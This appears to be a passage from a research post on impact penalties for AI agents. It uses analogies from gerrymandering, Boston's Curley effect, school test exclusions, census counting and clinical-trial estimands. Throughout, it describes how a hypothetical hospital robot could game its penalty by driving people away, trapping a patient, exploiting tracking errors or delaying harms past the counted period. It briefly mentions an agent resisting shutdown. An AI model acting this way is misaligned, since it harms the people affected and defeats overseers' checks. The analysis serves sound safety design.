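Politicians and schools are also scored on groups of people whose membership they can influence. A mayor's vote share covers only the people who vote in the city, and a school's pass rate covers only the pupils who sit the test. We have a much longer record of how politicians and schools respond to this than of how AI agents do.

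Suppose nine people vote on whether to build a road, and the supporters win 5 to 4. An official could reverse the result by striking two supporters off the voter roll, so that the road loses 4 to 3. Opponents could get the same result by making life so unpleasant for two supporters that they move away before the vote. Both methods are removal in the same sense that applies to an impact penalty, because two opinions no longer enter the total even though nobody has changed their mind about the road.

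Redrawing districts works differently. Suppose the nine voters elect a council of three, with three voters in each district. S stands for a supporter of the road and O for an opponent.

| Map | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | S S O | S S O | S O O | 2 to 1 for the road |
| Second | S S S | S O O | S O O | 2 to 1 against it |

All nine people's votes count under either map. The second map puts three supporters in one district, where two would have been enough to win, and leaves the other two supporters outnumbered. Drawing a map like this for political advantage is called gerrymandering. Like removing people from the count, it lets somebody change a result without changing anyone's opinion.

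A penalty that groups people before combining their harms has the same weakness. Suppose the delivery robot loses a point for each hospital ward where the average delay is over 5 seconds, and it has delayed four patients by 9, 8, 3 and 2 seconds. If the patients delayed by 9 and 2 seconds are in one ward and the other two are in another, both wards average 5.5 seconds and the robot loses two points. If the patients delayed by 9 and 8 seconds are in the same ward instead, that ward averages 8.5 seconds, the other averages 2.5, and the robot loses one point. A robot that could influence which ward each patient was in could halve its penalty this way. Keeping a fixed list of patients wouldn't prevent this, because all four would still be on the list.

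### The Curley effect

James Michael Curley won four terms as mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. His supporters were the city's poorer Irish residents, and he made it clear that he would be glad to see its richer Protestants of English descent leave. In *The Curley Effect*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2005) gave his name to a strategy in which a politician uses wasteful policies to drive opponents away, so that supporters make up more of the electorate.

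In their model, a city has two groups, and the other group has r members for each member of the mayor's group. The mayor takes an amount q from each member of the other group and gives the proceeds to his own. Some of the money is wasted, so each member of his group receives s·r·q, where s is less than 1. Votes depend on which group a candidate belongs to (a preference of strength v), on what the mayor's policies have done for the voter, and on personal tastes that vary between voters. The challenger comes from the mayor's own group with probability p. The mayor's only goal is to maximize his expected share of the vote.

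If personal tastes are spread evenly over a range, a small transfer raises the mayor's share when

m · v / (r(1 + r)) > (1 − s) · w / (2(1 − p))

Here m is how fast r falls as q rises, and w is how strongly voters react to a small gain or loss. The left side is the benefit of a friendlier electorate, and the right side is the support lost because the transfer takes more from one group than it gives to the other. The strategy therefore works best when people vote along group lines, opponents move away easily, little money is wasted, and the challenger is likely to come from the other group. If nobody moves, m is zero and the transfer can only lose votes.

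An invented city of 100 voters shows the size of the effect. Half the voters belong to the mayor's group, half the money is wasted, and the transfer lowers the mayor's support in the other group by 10 percentage points.

| | Support in his own group | Support in the other group | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 80% of 50 | 20% of 50 | 50% |
| Transfer, nobody leaves | 85% of 50 | 10% of 50 | 47.5% |
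| Transfer, 20 opponents leave | 83% of 50 | 10% of 30 | 55.6% |

The mayor's own group gains less in the last row because fewer people are left to tax, but his vote share is highest there. A vote share is an average in which each voter scores 1 or 0, so the mayor's expected share rises when he loses a voter who was less likely than average to support him.

Economists usually expect the opposite. In the tradition that Charles Tiebout began in 1956, local governments have a reason to treat residents well, because residents who are treated badly can leave and take their taxes with them. The outcome depends on what the government is trying to maximize, because when a rich opponent moves away, total tax revenue falls but the mayor's share of the vote rises. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that the effect is weaker because most politicians care about their city's wealth as well as about winning.

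Patience makes the problem worse in their model, because opponents take years to move and only a politician who expects to still be around then benefits. A discount factor close to 1 would have the same effect with an AI agent if driving people away reduced its reward now and lowered its penalty later.

Boston fits the story in several ways. Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish neighbourhoods while the downtown docks rotted. He gave public jobs to his supporters and told audiences that "the Anglo-Saxon is a joke". Between 1910 and 1950 the city's population grew by 19.5%, compared with 63.9% for the country. That was the slowest growth of any American city with more than 300,000 people in 1910. The old Protestant elite had moved out by 1950, and its last successful candidate for mayor won in 1925.

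None of this measures how many people left because of Curley. Streetcars and then cars were taking richer people to the suburbs anyway, and Boston covered only 48 square miles, so the suburbs were close. The strategy also failed often. Glaeser and Shleifer list five defeats in races for mayor, in 1917, 1937, 1940, 1949 and 1951, although they write in their abstract that Curley "kept winning elections". Four of these defeats came late in his career, when the electorate should have suited him best. A possible reason, based on the model, is that a friendlier electorate helps less as p rises. Once a city is mostly Irish, the mayor's rivals are likely to be Irish too, as were both of the men who beat Curley from 1937 onwards.

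Their other American case is Coleman Young, who became Detroit's first black mayor by winning the 1973 election by four points. Between 1970 and 1990 the black share of the city's population rose from 43.7% to 75.7%, and Young beat his last white opponent by 32 points. He later beat a black challenger by 20 points and then by 12. Detroit lost almost a third of its residents and its unemployment rate doubled over those two decades. The researchers say they can't be sure Young meant to drive white residents out, and they name suburban growth, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility to Young as other causes.

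They also ask why mayors of New York and Chicago didn't do the same. New York covered six times Boston's area, which made it harder to push people over the boundary, and Chicago's Harold Washington took office at 60, perhaps too late to benefit from a slow change in the electorate. They call these explanations "merely conjectural". The paper therefore explains when the incentive exists much better than it shows whether these mayors acted on it. Aney and Ho's study of Chinese drivers also had to distinguish having an incentive from acting on it, but they had accident data to test this with.

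### Working out whom to delete

Somebody who controls the electoral roll can delete voters, which is faster and more precise than driving them out. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied how hard it is to choose which voters to delete. The attacker knows how everybody will vote and may delete at most k voters. The problem is to decide whether any such deletion makes the attacker's favoured candidate win. *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013) notes that the related problem of adding voters also describes honest campaigning, such as choosing which k people to offer a ride to the polls.

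With only two candidates, an attacker can beat any rule that follows the majority by deleting enough of the majority, as in the vote about the road. Bartholdi and colleagues hoped that computational difficulty could offer some protection, since an attacker might give up if finding the right voters to delete took too long. Researchers call a voting rule resistant if the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as elections get larger, and vulnerable otherwise.

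Plurality voting, where each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, is vulnerable. *Optimally Protecting Elections* makes the point that it is also widely used. The attacker only has to cut each rival down to one vote fewer than the favourite, which takes

Σ max(0, nⱼ − n + 1)

deletions, where n is the favourite's number of votes and nⱼ is the number for rival j. If the rivals have 50 and 47 votes and the favourite has 45, the attacker has to delete 6 of the first rival's voters and 3 of the second's. For the road, the formula gives 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

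Choosing which voters to delete is harder when each ballot gives points to several candidates. Suppose every voter approves of three candidates, and 30 rivals are each one point ahead of the favourite. Deleting a voter takes a point from each of the three candidates that voter approved. Ten deletions are enough for a tie only if the attacker finds ten voters whose approvals cover all 30 rivals without overlapping, and finding such a set is a standard NP-hard problem. When each voter approves of only two candidates, it becomes a pairing problem that fast methods can solve.

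Schnoor (2016) classifies all scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, by whether deleting voters is easy or hard to plan. It is easy if each ballot gives a point to one or two candidates, or to all but one, two or three. It is also easy for a slightly more general version of the all-but-two rule, and for a rule that gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 0 to the last and 1 to everyone else. It is hard for every other scoring rule, including the Borda count, where points fall by one with each position.

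NP-hardness is weak protection, however, because it concerns the worst case. No known method is fast on every election, but one may be fast on the election the attacker wants to change. The problem also gets hard only as the number of candidates grows. Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, so a program can quickly try every combination of how many voters to delete from each ranking. An attacker willing to delete a few more voters than necessary can often find a good enough set with a rough method.

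Impact penalties don't have even this protection. An agent that knows how much each person is harmed can lower a sum, an average or a worst case as far as k removals allow by sorting the list and removing the k people harmed most. A computer can sort a million numbers in under a second, and an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have to do the calculation.

### Who counts towards representation

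Governments also have to decide whom to count when they share out seats, and they can include people who can't vote. American states normally count children when drawing districts, for example. In *Evenwel v. Abbott*, two Texas voters objected to this practice. Texas had given its senate districts equal numbers of people, so eligible voters had more influence in districts with more children and noncitizens. The two voters wanted districts with equal numbers of eligible voters instead. In 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Texas could count everyone, since representatives serve all the residents of a district. It didn't decide whether a state could choose to count only eligible voters.

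A hospital that based its robot's penalty on complaints would be making a choice like the one the plaintiffs wanted. It would count only people able to complain, so the robot could block an unconscious patient's bed all day without penalty.

Prisoners are counted but have almost no say. The census counts them where they are held, and nearly every state bars people imprisoned for a serious crime from voting. In Anamosa, Iowa, inmates of a state prison made up almost the whole population of one city council ward, and in 2005 a man won the ward's seat with two write-in votes. The ward's few other residents had far more influence than people elsewhere in the city. Several states, beginning with Maryland and New York, now count prisoners at their previous home addresses when they draw districts. An impact penalty could also count people without giving them a say if it divided by everybody in the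 building but gave some of them a weight of zero.

The largest current dispute is over the US census. The Constitution requires seats in the House of Representatives to be divided according to the "whole number of persons in each State". In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new rules for the 2030 count. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) summarizes the main changes. Noncitizens without green cards would no longer count when Congress divides up the seats. A person's home would be the place where they had lawfully spent the most days between January 3 and April 1, instead of where they lived on a single census day. The questionnaire could no longer include questions about race, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

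The Census Bureau bases its case on "usual residence", which has guided the count since 1790. In 1992 the Supreme Court said that this term could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place" when it upheld a decision to count federal employees who were overseas, a group the Bureau had left out of nearly every census before 1970. The Bureau argues that if a tie to a state can justify counting people who are absent, the lack of a tie can justify leaving out people who are present. The ACLU (2026), the civil liberties organization, replies that the Constitution says "persons" and that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live, regardless of citizenship.

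The House has a fixed 435 seats, so any seat one state loses goes to another. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that leaving out undocumented immigrants could have moved three seats, from California, Florida and Texas to Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. A 2025 study of elections since 1980 found that leaving them out would have had little effect on which party controlled the House. Neither estimate covers immigrants with temporary legal status, whom the proposed rule would also exclude. Partisan advantage is therefore not an obvious reason for the proposal, and neither is a state's interest in keeping its seats. Florida might have lost one, yet its Attorney General requested the exclusion in *Florida petition for rulemaking to Census Bureau*.

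The public filed nearly 150,000 comments before the November 2 deadline, most of them against the rule. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition that analyzes the proposal, listed no final rule as of early December. The Bureau must send Congress the subjects of the 2030 questionnaire by April 2027.

The people the rule would leave out would still live under the laws Congress passes, so the rule would shrink the counted set but not the affected set. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether seats should be allocated by the number of residents or of members of the political community, which counting cannot settle. If residents are the right basis, leaving these people out is a scope error. Otherwise, the present count has been too wide all along.

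### A vote can't decide who votes

When people vote on who belongs to their community, the result can depend on who is allowed to vote. Suppose the nine people who voted on the road now have to decide whether two of them belong in the community. Five people, including the two themselves, want the two to stay. If all nine vote, the two stay by 5 to 4. If the two can't vote on their own membership, they lose it by 4 to 3. In each case, the majority approves a community made up of exactly the people who were allowed to vote.

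In 1983, Frederick Whelan called the question of who belongs to a democratic group the boundary problem. He argued that democratic procedures can't settle it, because a group has to exist before it can use them. Something else has to settle membership first, such as a constitution, a war or an accident of history.

Missouri, for example, sued the Census Bureau to exclude unauthorized immigrants from the count, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants*. Civil rights groups asked to join the case on the other side because they thought the administration had no interest in defending those immigrants. The judge never ruled on their request. Missouri dropped the suit in September after the administration proposed much of what the state wanted, so the case ended without any party that aimed to keep the immigrants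 in the count.

One popular answer to the boundary problem is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that this principle is circular as it stands, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. A proposed road, for example, affects the people along its route if it is built, but may not affect them otherwise. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

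An impact penalty becomes circular in the same way if its designer tries to count "everyone the robot affects", because the robot's choice of route partly determines who is counted. Goodin's solution would be to count everybody whom any route could affect. That is more practical for a penalty than for an election, because people the robot leaves alone add nothing to a sum of harms. If the penalty used an average instead, those people would lower it, so a designer who counted the whole hospital would make the penalty for hurting one patient small.

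### Keeping weak pupils out of the test

Schools provide better measurements than city politics because officials record who took each test and who didn't. In the 1990s, Texas rated its schools partly on the share of pupils who passed a state test, and schools could exempt some pupils, such as those in special education. The rating system had cut-offs, so an extra exemption could help one school's rating but make no difference to another's. In *Tinkering toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback examined whether exemptions rose more where the rating system rewarded them, and found a moderate amount of manipulation.

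David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which exactly two students were suspended, which let him compare punishments for the same event. Education Week (2006) reports that in 60% of these cases one student got a longer suspension than the other. Schools punished low-performing students more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the state tests, when a long suspension could keep a student from taking them. The gap grew only in the grades whose test results had high stakes for the school.

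That last comparison makes the study convincing. If teachers had simply lost patience with weak students in the spring, the gap should have grown in every grade.

Rewarding schools for improvement changes which students a school would want to keep away from the tests, but removing students can still help it. A spokeswoman for Florida's education department told Education Week that keeping low-achieving students away would no longer help a school, because the state had based rewards on improvement instead of overall performance since 2002. Suppose that three students' scores go from 40 to 50, from 60 to 65 and from 80 to 80. Their average score this year is 65, and removing the weakest student raises it to 72.5. Their average improvement is 5 points. Removing the weakest student lowers that to 2.5, but removing the strongest, who didn't improve, raises it to 7.5.

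Congress took a different approach and set a minimum for participation. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, a school had to test at least 95% of its pupils, and of each sufficiently large group within it, or it missed its yearly target however good its results were. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 put the same figure into the formula for the pass rate:

pass rate = passes / max(number tested, 0.95 × number enrolled)

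Suppose a school has 100 pupils, of whom 80 would pass.

| Pupils kept out of the test | Rate among those tested | Rate under the 2015 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 80% |
| 5 who would fail | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| All 20 who would fail | 100% | 84.2% |

The school can still gain 4.2 points by excluding five pupils, but excluding more does not raise its score further, because each additional absence counts as a failure. This rule is the opposite of the software error that scores a missing person as zero harm. Medical statisticians follow a related principle when they include patients who dropped out of a trial in its final analysis.

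The formula works because it divides by the number of pupils enrolled rather than the number tested. In Texas and Florida, the schools being scored also decided which pupils to exempt or suspend, so they could change their scores using powers they had for other reasons. An impact penalty likewise needs a list of people kept by someone the robot can't influence. Anyone missing from the records should count as badly harmed until someone finds out what happened to them.

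Schools have some control even over enrolment. In El Paso, Texas, federal accountability for high schools depended on tests taken in tenth grade. Administrators kept weak students out of that grade by holding some back in ninth and moving others straight to eleventh. They also discouraged some students from attending at all. A school could then satisfy the 95% rule by testing every tenth-grader still enrolled. The district's superintendent, Lorenzo García, pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison in 2012.

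## Does a penalty over persistent identities close the gap?

The 2015 school formula works from the enrolment list, so a pupil who misses the test still counts. A designer can build an impact penalty in the same way, by settling a list of named individuals at a stated time and adding up the harm to everyone on it, wherever they go. The software measures each person's harm by comparing what happened to them with what would have happened to the same person under the baseline:

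penalty = Σ max(0, Uᵢ(baseline) − Uᵢ(actual))

The sum covers every person i on the list, and Uᵢ measures how well things go for that person. If a visitor would have reached her ward in 60 seconds but takes 150 by the stairs, she adds 90 to the penalty even though she has left the corridor. Krakovna and colleagues give the general form of such penalties as a weighted sum of losses over various "sources of value", which here are people.

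Comparing groups instead of individuals would reopen the loophole. Suppose three visitors would have needed 40, 60 and 110 seconds to get through, an average of 70. If the robot drives out the slowest and leaves the others alone, the average in the corridor falls to 50, which looks like an improvement. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients die during a trial. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a hypothetical trial in which knee surgery raises the risk of death and the outcome is knee pain a year later. The people who survive surgery may differ from those who survive without it, so comparing the two groups' pain may not measure the effect of surgery. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes a causal effect as a comparison of outcomes for the same set of units under different treatments.

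If the software can't find out what happened to someone who left, it can use a departure charge, D, in place of their harm. The table shows the total penalty for the three people with harms of 2, 3 and 10.

| Departure charge | Nobody removed | Without the 2 | Without the 3 | Without the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 | 15 | 23 | 22 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 25 | 24 | 17 |

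With no charge, the fixed list is no better than a list of the people present. A charge of 6 protects the two people with less harm but not the third. At 10 the robot breaks even by removing the third person, and above 10 any removal raises the penalty. (The charge has to be larger still if the person's absence helps the robot with its task.)

If the list is correct and D, the entry for each absent person, is at least as large as the harm it replaces, no removal can lower the penalty under any of the three aggregators. The number of names never changes, so the average is the sum divided by a constant, and both fall only if D is smaller than the harm it replaces. The worst-case penalty can't fall either, because replacing an entry with one at least as large can't lower the maximum.

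Penalizing every departure would give the robot a reason to block the exit, since visitors eventually go home. Comparing what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened otherwise avoids this. Someone who would have left at three o'clock anyway adds nothing to the penalty by leaving then, but the software has to predict when each person would have left.

### The date on the list

In a clinical trial, the list of patients closes when researchers assign them to treatments at random, before treatment starts, so the treatment can't affect who is on it. Under the intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse each patient as part of the group they were assigned to, even if the patient stopped taking the drug. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug regulators and companies, adds that researchers should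 keep assessing patients who depart from the planned treatment.

The hospital should likewise fix the robot's list before the robot first acts. If it drew up a new list each morning, patients who stopped using the corridor yesterday would be missing today, so the set of people counted would still shrink, only more slowly.

Researchers sometimes exclude people after they have joined a trial. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of two ways of giving fluid during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients recover or become too ill after joining the trial, so surgeons cancel their operations. The analysis can exclude these patients because the choice of fluid method doesn't affect whether the operation goes ahead. By the same reasoning, the hospital could exclude a visitor whose appointment the clinic cancelled, but not one who stopped using the corridor.

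The stepwise inaction baseline makes it easy to choose the wrong date for the list of agents. The baseline starts from the current state at every step, so a programmer will probably take the list from there too. Suppose the robot can see a patient through the open door of her room. It pushes a trolley against the door and traps her for 100 steps, at a harm of 1 per step. Later it blocks a nurse who is bringing her a meal, which harms the patient by another 30.

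| List and baseline | Penalty for the trolley | Penalty for blocking the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| People in view after each action, stepwise | 0 | 0 |
| People in view before each action, stepwise | 1 | 0 |
| People in view before each action, stepwise with forecasts | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed list, stepwise with forecasts | 100 | 30 |
| Fixed list, inaction from the start | 100 | 30 |

If the software reads the list after each action, it never counts the patient. If it reads the list beforehand, it counts one step of harm, and from then on the closed door is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem with objects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the baseline already includes the broken vase by the time it breaks. To solve this, they forecast what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and compare the forecasts. An earlier method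 compared them at a single future moment, so it missed anything that happened later.

With forecasts, the penalty counts the trolley's whole effect, but it also needs a fixed list of agents to count what the robot does to the patient once she is out of sight. If the robot moves the trolley after 50 steps, it lowers its penalty by 50 points when the baseline is inaction from the start. It gains nothing under the stepwise baseline, because all 100 points have already been counted.

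*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that proposed attainable utility preservation, deliberately uses a moving baseline. In one example, an agent expects to stay switched on, then sees a person getting ready to switch it off. It then measures change against a world in which it is about to be switched off, so resisting would count as an impact. This reset is desirable for an off-switch, but when a patient is behind a closed door, it makes her absence part of the baseline.

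The post also rejects the idea behind a fixed list, stating that "Impact isn't about object identities". A measure without identities spares the designer from having to specify what a person is or when two sightings are of the same person. But attainable utility measures the acting agent's own abilities, and the agent can trap a patient without changing them.

The designer has to decide when the penalty stops counting effects on the listed agents, as well as when to draw up the list. The post describes "impact shunting", in which an agent delays an effect until after the period that the penalty covers. If the robot's penalty covered only its shift, it could leave the trolley where it would trap someone that evening. The penalty would include this effect if its forecasts ran past the end of the shift.

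### A penalty with a memory

A corridor may be empty at noon because nobody came or because the robot drove three people out at eleven. If everything else is the same, a penalty that depends only on the current state is the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning usually assumes rewards of this kind, called Markovian rewards.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies the same difficulty with fairness. In its running example, a server hands out 24 doughnuts to three children. The children eat each doughnut immediately, so the current state doesn't show how many each child has had. The paper defines a status function that takes the whole history and returns one number for each of n people, such as a count of doughnuts. A fixed-list penalty has the same structure, with a running record of harm for each of n names.

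Keeping a record for each person also affects how the penalty combines harms. If the robot delays a different patient by one second at each of ten steps, the worst delay at each step is one second, and these add up to 10. The total is also 10 if it delays the same patient every time. Adding up each patient's delays before taking the worst gives 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The paper makes the general point that combining people's scores at each moment loses track of who was badly treated.

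To make such a score usable in ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer adds a memory to the state and a rule for updating it after every action. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has a finite number of possible values and a machine with a finite number of internal states can work out the value by reading the history one step at a time. A running total with no upper limit does not meet these conditions, though they point out that in practice the run may end before the memory fills up.

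A finite memory can still be hard to learn with. If 20 people can each have a harm from 0 to 10, the memory has more than 600 billion billion possible contents. Storing one of them takes only 20 numbers, but the agent has to learn how to act with all of them. Because the memory doesn't affect how the world behaves, the researchers' software can work out after each real step what the score would have been with other memory contents, and it trains the agent on those cases too. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, agents trained this way distributed the doughnuts more fairly than agents with other kinds of memory.

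One of the other agents used a recurrent neural network, which must learn what to remember. The researchers say it focused on the recent past instead of the whole history. A penalty that relied on a learned memory might therefore lose its record of the oldest removals first.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) makes old events fade so that the memory stays bounded however long the system runs. This is reasonable for sharing out doughnuts, but if a departure charge of 10 faded by 5% a step, less than 0.06 would be left after 100 steps, and the robot would have almost no reason to let the person back in.

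Agents that plan ahead need a further safeguard. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an agent that uses penalties only to compare future plans. It would never plan to press a harmful button more than five times, but if the presses kept failing to produce the result it wanted, it could make a new plan each time and go on pressing. The post's remedy is to include past penalties in the score of any plan that involves acting. Without this rule, a robot could drive out one visitor after another and score each removal as if it were the first.

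### Recognizing the same person

A fixed list also makes identity errors more serious. If the software loses sight of a woman and gives her a new label when she returns, a list of the people present still includes her, but a fixed list doesn't because it closed before the new label existed. Her old label counts as a departure, and any further harm to her adds nothing to the penalty. With a departure charge of 10, the robot could incur 10 points once and then delay her for any length of time.

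Tracking software makes this mistake after short gaps. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) tested a system that follows vehicles from a drone. The system recognized four vehicles after a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof had hidden them, but gave a new label to one that was out of sight for 50 frames, which is less than two seconds at 30 frames a second.

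The software can also swap the labels of two people who overlap in the picture, and the error carries over into later frames. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) reduces these errors by not updating a person's stored appearance while someone else overlaps them, and by checking the match again once they separate. The tracker still switched identities 837 times on one standard set of test videos and 719 times on another, although only about 30% of its switches were long-lasting.

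Swapping two people's identities can lower the penalty even when it is a sum, because the formula counts losses and ignores gains. If the robot makes one visitor 40 seconds late and gets another to her ward 40 seconds early, the penalty should be 40. But if the two would normally have arrived 40 seconds apart and the software confuses them, it may record both as on time, which makes the penalty zero. A robot could learn to bunch people together if that lowered its penalty, though nobody has tested this.

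Recognizing people after hours or months is harder. Researchers test this by giving software a picture of a person and checking whether its best match from a gallery shows the same person. On Market1501, a standard benchmark, the method in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) is right 96.5% of the time. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) uses a test closer to a hospital's needs, with recordings of 22 people in an office over seven months, wearing different clothes on different days.

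| Method | Same session | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialized model | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Two specialized models, with a general vision-language model as judge | 77.4% | 46.9% |

Even the better method was wrong more than half the time when people came back on another day. The test was also easier than real use in one respect. Everyone in the pictures was in the gallery, so the software never had to decide whether somebody was new. Wristbands would work better for patients, but most visitors don't wear them.

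The software can keep several candidates instead of choosing one name. When the two specialized models disagreed, a shortlist of up to 16 candidate pictures included the right person 91% of the time. The penalty could divide the harm among the candidates according to their probabilities, as with other estimates of unseen harm.

### What to enter for someone who has gone

Even with a complete list of correctly identified people, the designer must still decide what number to assign to someone who is absent. Janvin, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, show why following everyone isn't enough. In SPRINT, a large trial, patients on intensive blood pressure treatment had more episodes of acute kidney injury than those on standard treatment, but they were also less likely to die. The extra episodes might have occurred only because these patients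 lived longer, since a dead patient can't have another kidney injury. Conversely, a treatment that killed everyone immediately would lead to no recorded injuries, even if the researchers counted every enrolled patient.

Under the ICH guideline, researchers should decide in advance how to handle events, such as stopping the drug or dying, that change the meaning of a patient's later measurements or prevent them from existing. The guideline lists five strategies, each for answering a different question about the treatment. The estimand is the precise effect that researchers want to measure.

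All five have a counterpart in an impact penalty. Suppose the person with a harm of 10 has suffered 4 so far and will suffer 6 more if she stays. If the robot drives her out, she will suffer another 9 on the stairs instead of 6. The other two people still contribute 5.

| Strategy | What the trial uses | Entry if she leaves | Total if she stays | Total if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The patient's actual outcome, whatever happened | 13 | 15 | 18 |
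| Composite | A set value for the event itself, here 20 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Hypothetical | The outcome if the event had not happened | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| While on treatment | Outcomes before the event | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| Principal stratum | Only patients who would avoid the event under either treatment | None | 5 | 5 |

The total falls only under the while-on-treatment strategy, which counts people only while they are under observation. This is the original loophole, even though a person who is no longer observed stays on the list.

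The strategy has proper uses in medicine, for example to find out whether a drug relieved dying patients' symptoms while they lived. But it can make a useless drug look effective. Kahan and colleagues give the example of an asthma trial in which everyone's breathing gets worse over time. Suppose all patients score 80 after one month and 60 after three, and half the patients on the drug stop taking it after the first month. The average last counted score is then 70 with the drug and 60 without it, although the drug did nothing.

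Dividing the penalty by the time people were present doesn't help. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure of this type, the number of events per unit of time alive. If the robot delays a patient by 1 second in the first minute, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, the average is 2 seconds a minute. If the patient gives up after two minutes, the average falls to 1.5.

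The treatment policy strategy is the most accurate of the five, but it requires someone to measure the harm on the stairs. It can't cover death because, in ICH's words, "Measurements after a subject dies do not exist."

The hypothetical strategy removes the reward for getting someone out of the count, since the robot receives the same penalty as if she had stayed. But it doesn't count the extra 3 units she suffers by leaving, so the robot still gains by driving her out if an empty corridor helps it deliver its parcels.

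Under the principal stratum strategy, the penalty would cover only people whom the robot would never drive out, however it behaved. The robot couldn't lower the penalty by removing anyone else, but it could harm them without being penalized. In *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing patients who would survive under either treatment with those who happen to survive. The two groups are interchangeable only if the treatment doesn't affect who dies, and the equivalent condition fails here because the robot can affect who leaves.

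The composite strategy used in clinical trials is equivalent to a departure charge. ICH describes it as a way to carry out the intention-to-treat principle when an outcome doesn't exist but the event itself shows how the patient fared. Pham and colleagues applied it to a trial of radiotherapy for patients whose cancer was pressing on the spinal canal. They gave patients who died a quality-of-life score of 0 out of 100, but noted that a negative score might be right if patients think some states are worse than any on the scale, and that doctors and patients should be consulted on the choice. A robot's designer has to make the same judgement about the size of the charge, but it must be at least large enough to offset the robot's incentive to remove people.

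Trials sometimes count good outcomes instead of bad ones, so that they don't need a special penalty for patients who die. The bowel surgery trial measures how many of the 90 days after enrolment a patient spends alive and out of hospital. A patient who dies in hospital on day 10 has spent fewer days there than one who goes home on day 20, but the first scores 0 and the second can score 70. A hospital could similarly count the trips that people on the list complete on time instead of their delays, so a missing person would still score zero, but zero would be the worst score.

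Pham and colleagues compared four of the strategies, all but treatment policy, on the radiotherapy data. The estimated difference in quality of life between one dose and several ranged only from about −2.8 to −4.0 points, and none of the estimates was clearly different from zero. That agreement shouldn't reassure a robot's designer, because death rates by week 8 were nearly equal in the two groups, at 38% and 40%, so how the strategies handled deaths could make little difference. An agent that learns to remove people makes departures more common under one policy than another, and the strategies then give different estimates. ICH asks for particular care with the while-on-treatment strategy in that situation.

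### Estimating the harm to people who left

Most people who leave a corridor are alive, so their delay exists even though nobody has recorded it. ICH treats this as missing data, a separate problem from outcomes that don't exist. It advises researchers to plan how they will record why data are missing, since a patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have stopped treatment because it wasn't working. Similarly, a visitor listed as "left camera view" may have got tired of waiting for the robot.

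Researchers can estimate missing data from similar patients. In the radiotherapy trial, only about 36% of patients had quality-of-life scores at week 8, and around a quarter were alive but had no score. Pham and colleagues estimated the missing scores by assuming that patients without scores resembled patients with scores whose recorded information was similar.

This assumption would fail for a robot that chooses whom to drive away. If it removes the person with a harm of 10 and the software fills in the average of the other two, 2.5, the penalty drops from 15 to 7.5. The robot gains most by removing people who have suffered much more than those who remain, and the estimate is least accurate for these people.

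Trial statisticians test this kind of assumption by repeating the analysis with different ones. A designer could do the same, but unlike a drug, a robot in training may adapt to the method by learning which departures the software underestimates. Interviews with a random sample of visitors would give better evidence here too, provided the robot can't influence who is in the sample or what they report.

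## What does a fixed list get wrong?

A fixed list protects only the people originally on it. If a random tenth of a hospital's patients go home each day and new ones take their beds, fewer than half of the patients on the robot's list will still be there after a week, and about 4% after a month. By then the robot could delay almost everyone in the building without penalty. It would also have a reason to shift harm onto new patients. For example, it would delay a new patient by 50 seconds to avoid delaying a listed patient by 5.

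The entries don't have to be names, though. The second agent in Craft World counted before it entered the room because the designer had given it an entry in advance. A hospital that expects 40 visitors tomorrow could open 40 entries today and assign one to each visitor on arrival. It would then have to keep each entry tied to the same person. Otherwise the robot could lower its penalty by scaring off an impatient visitor and letting a more patient one take over the entry.

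### Who may add a name

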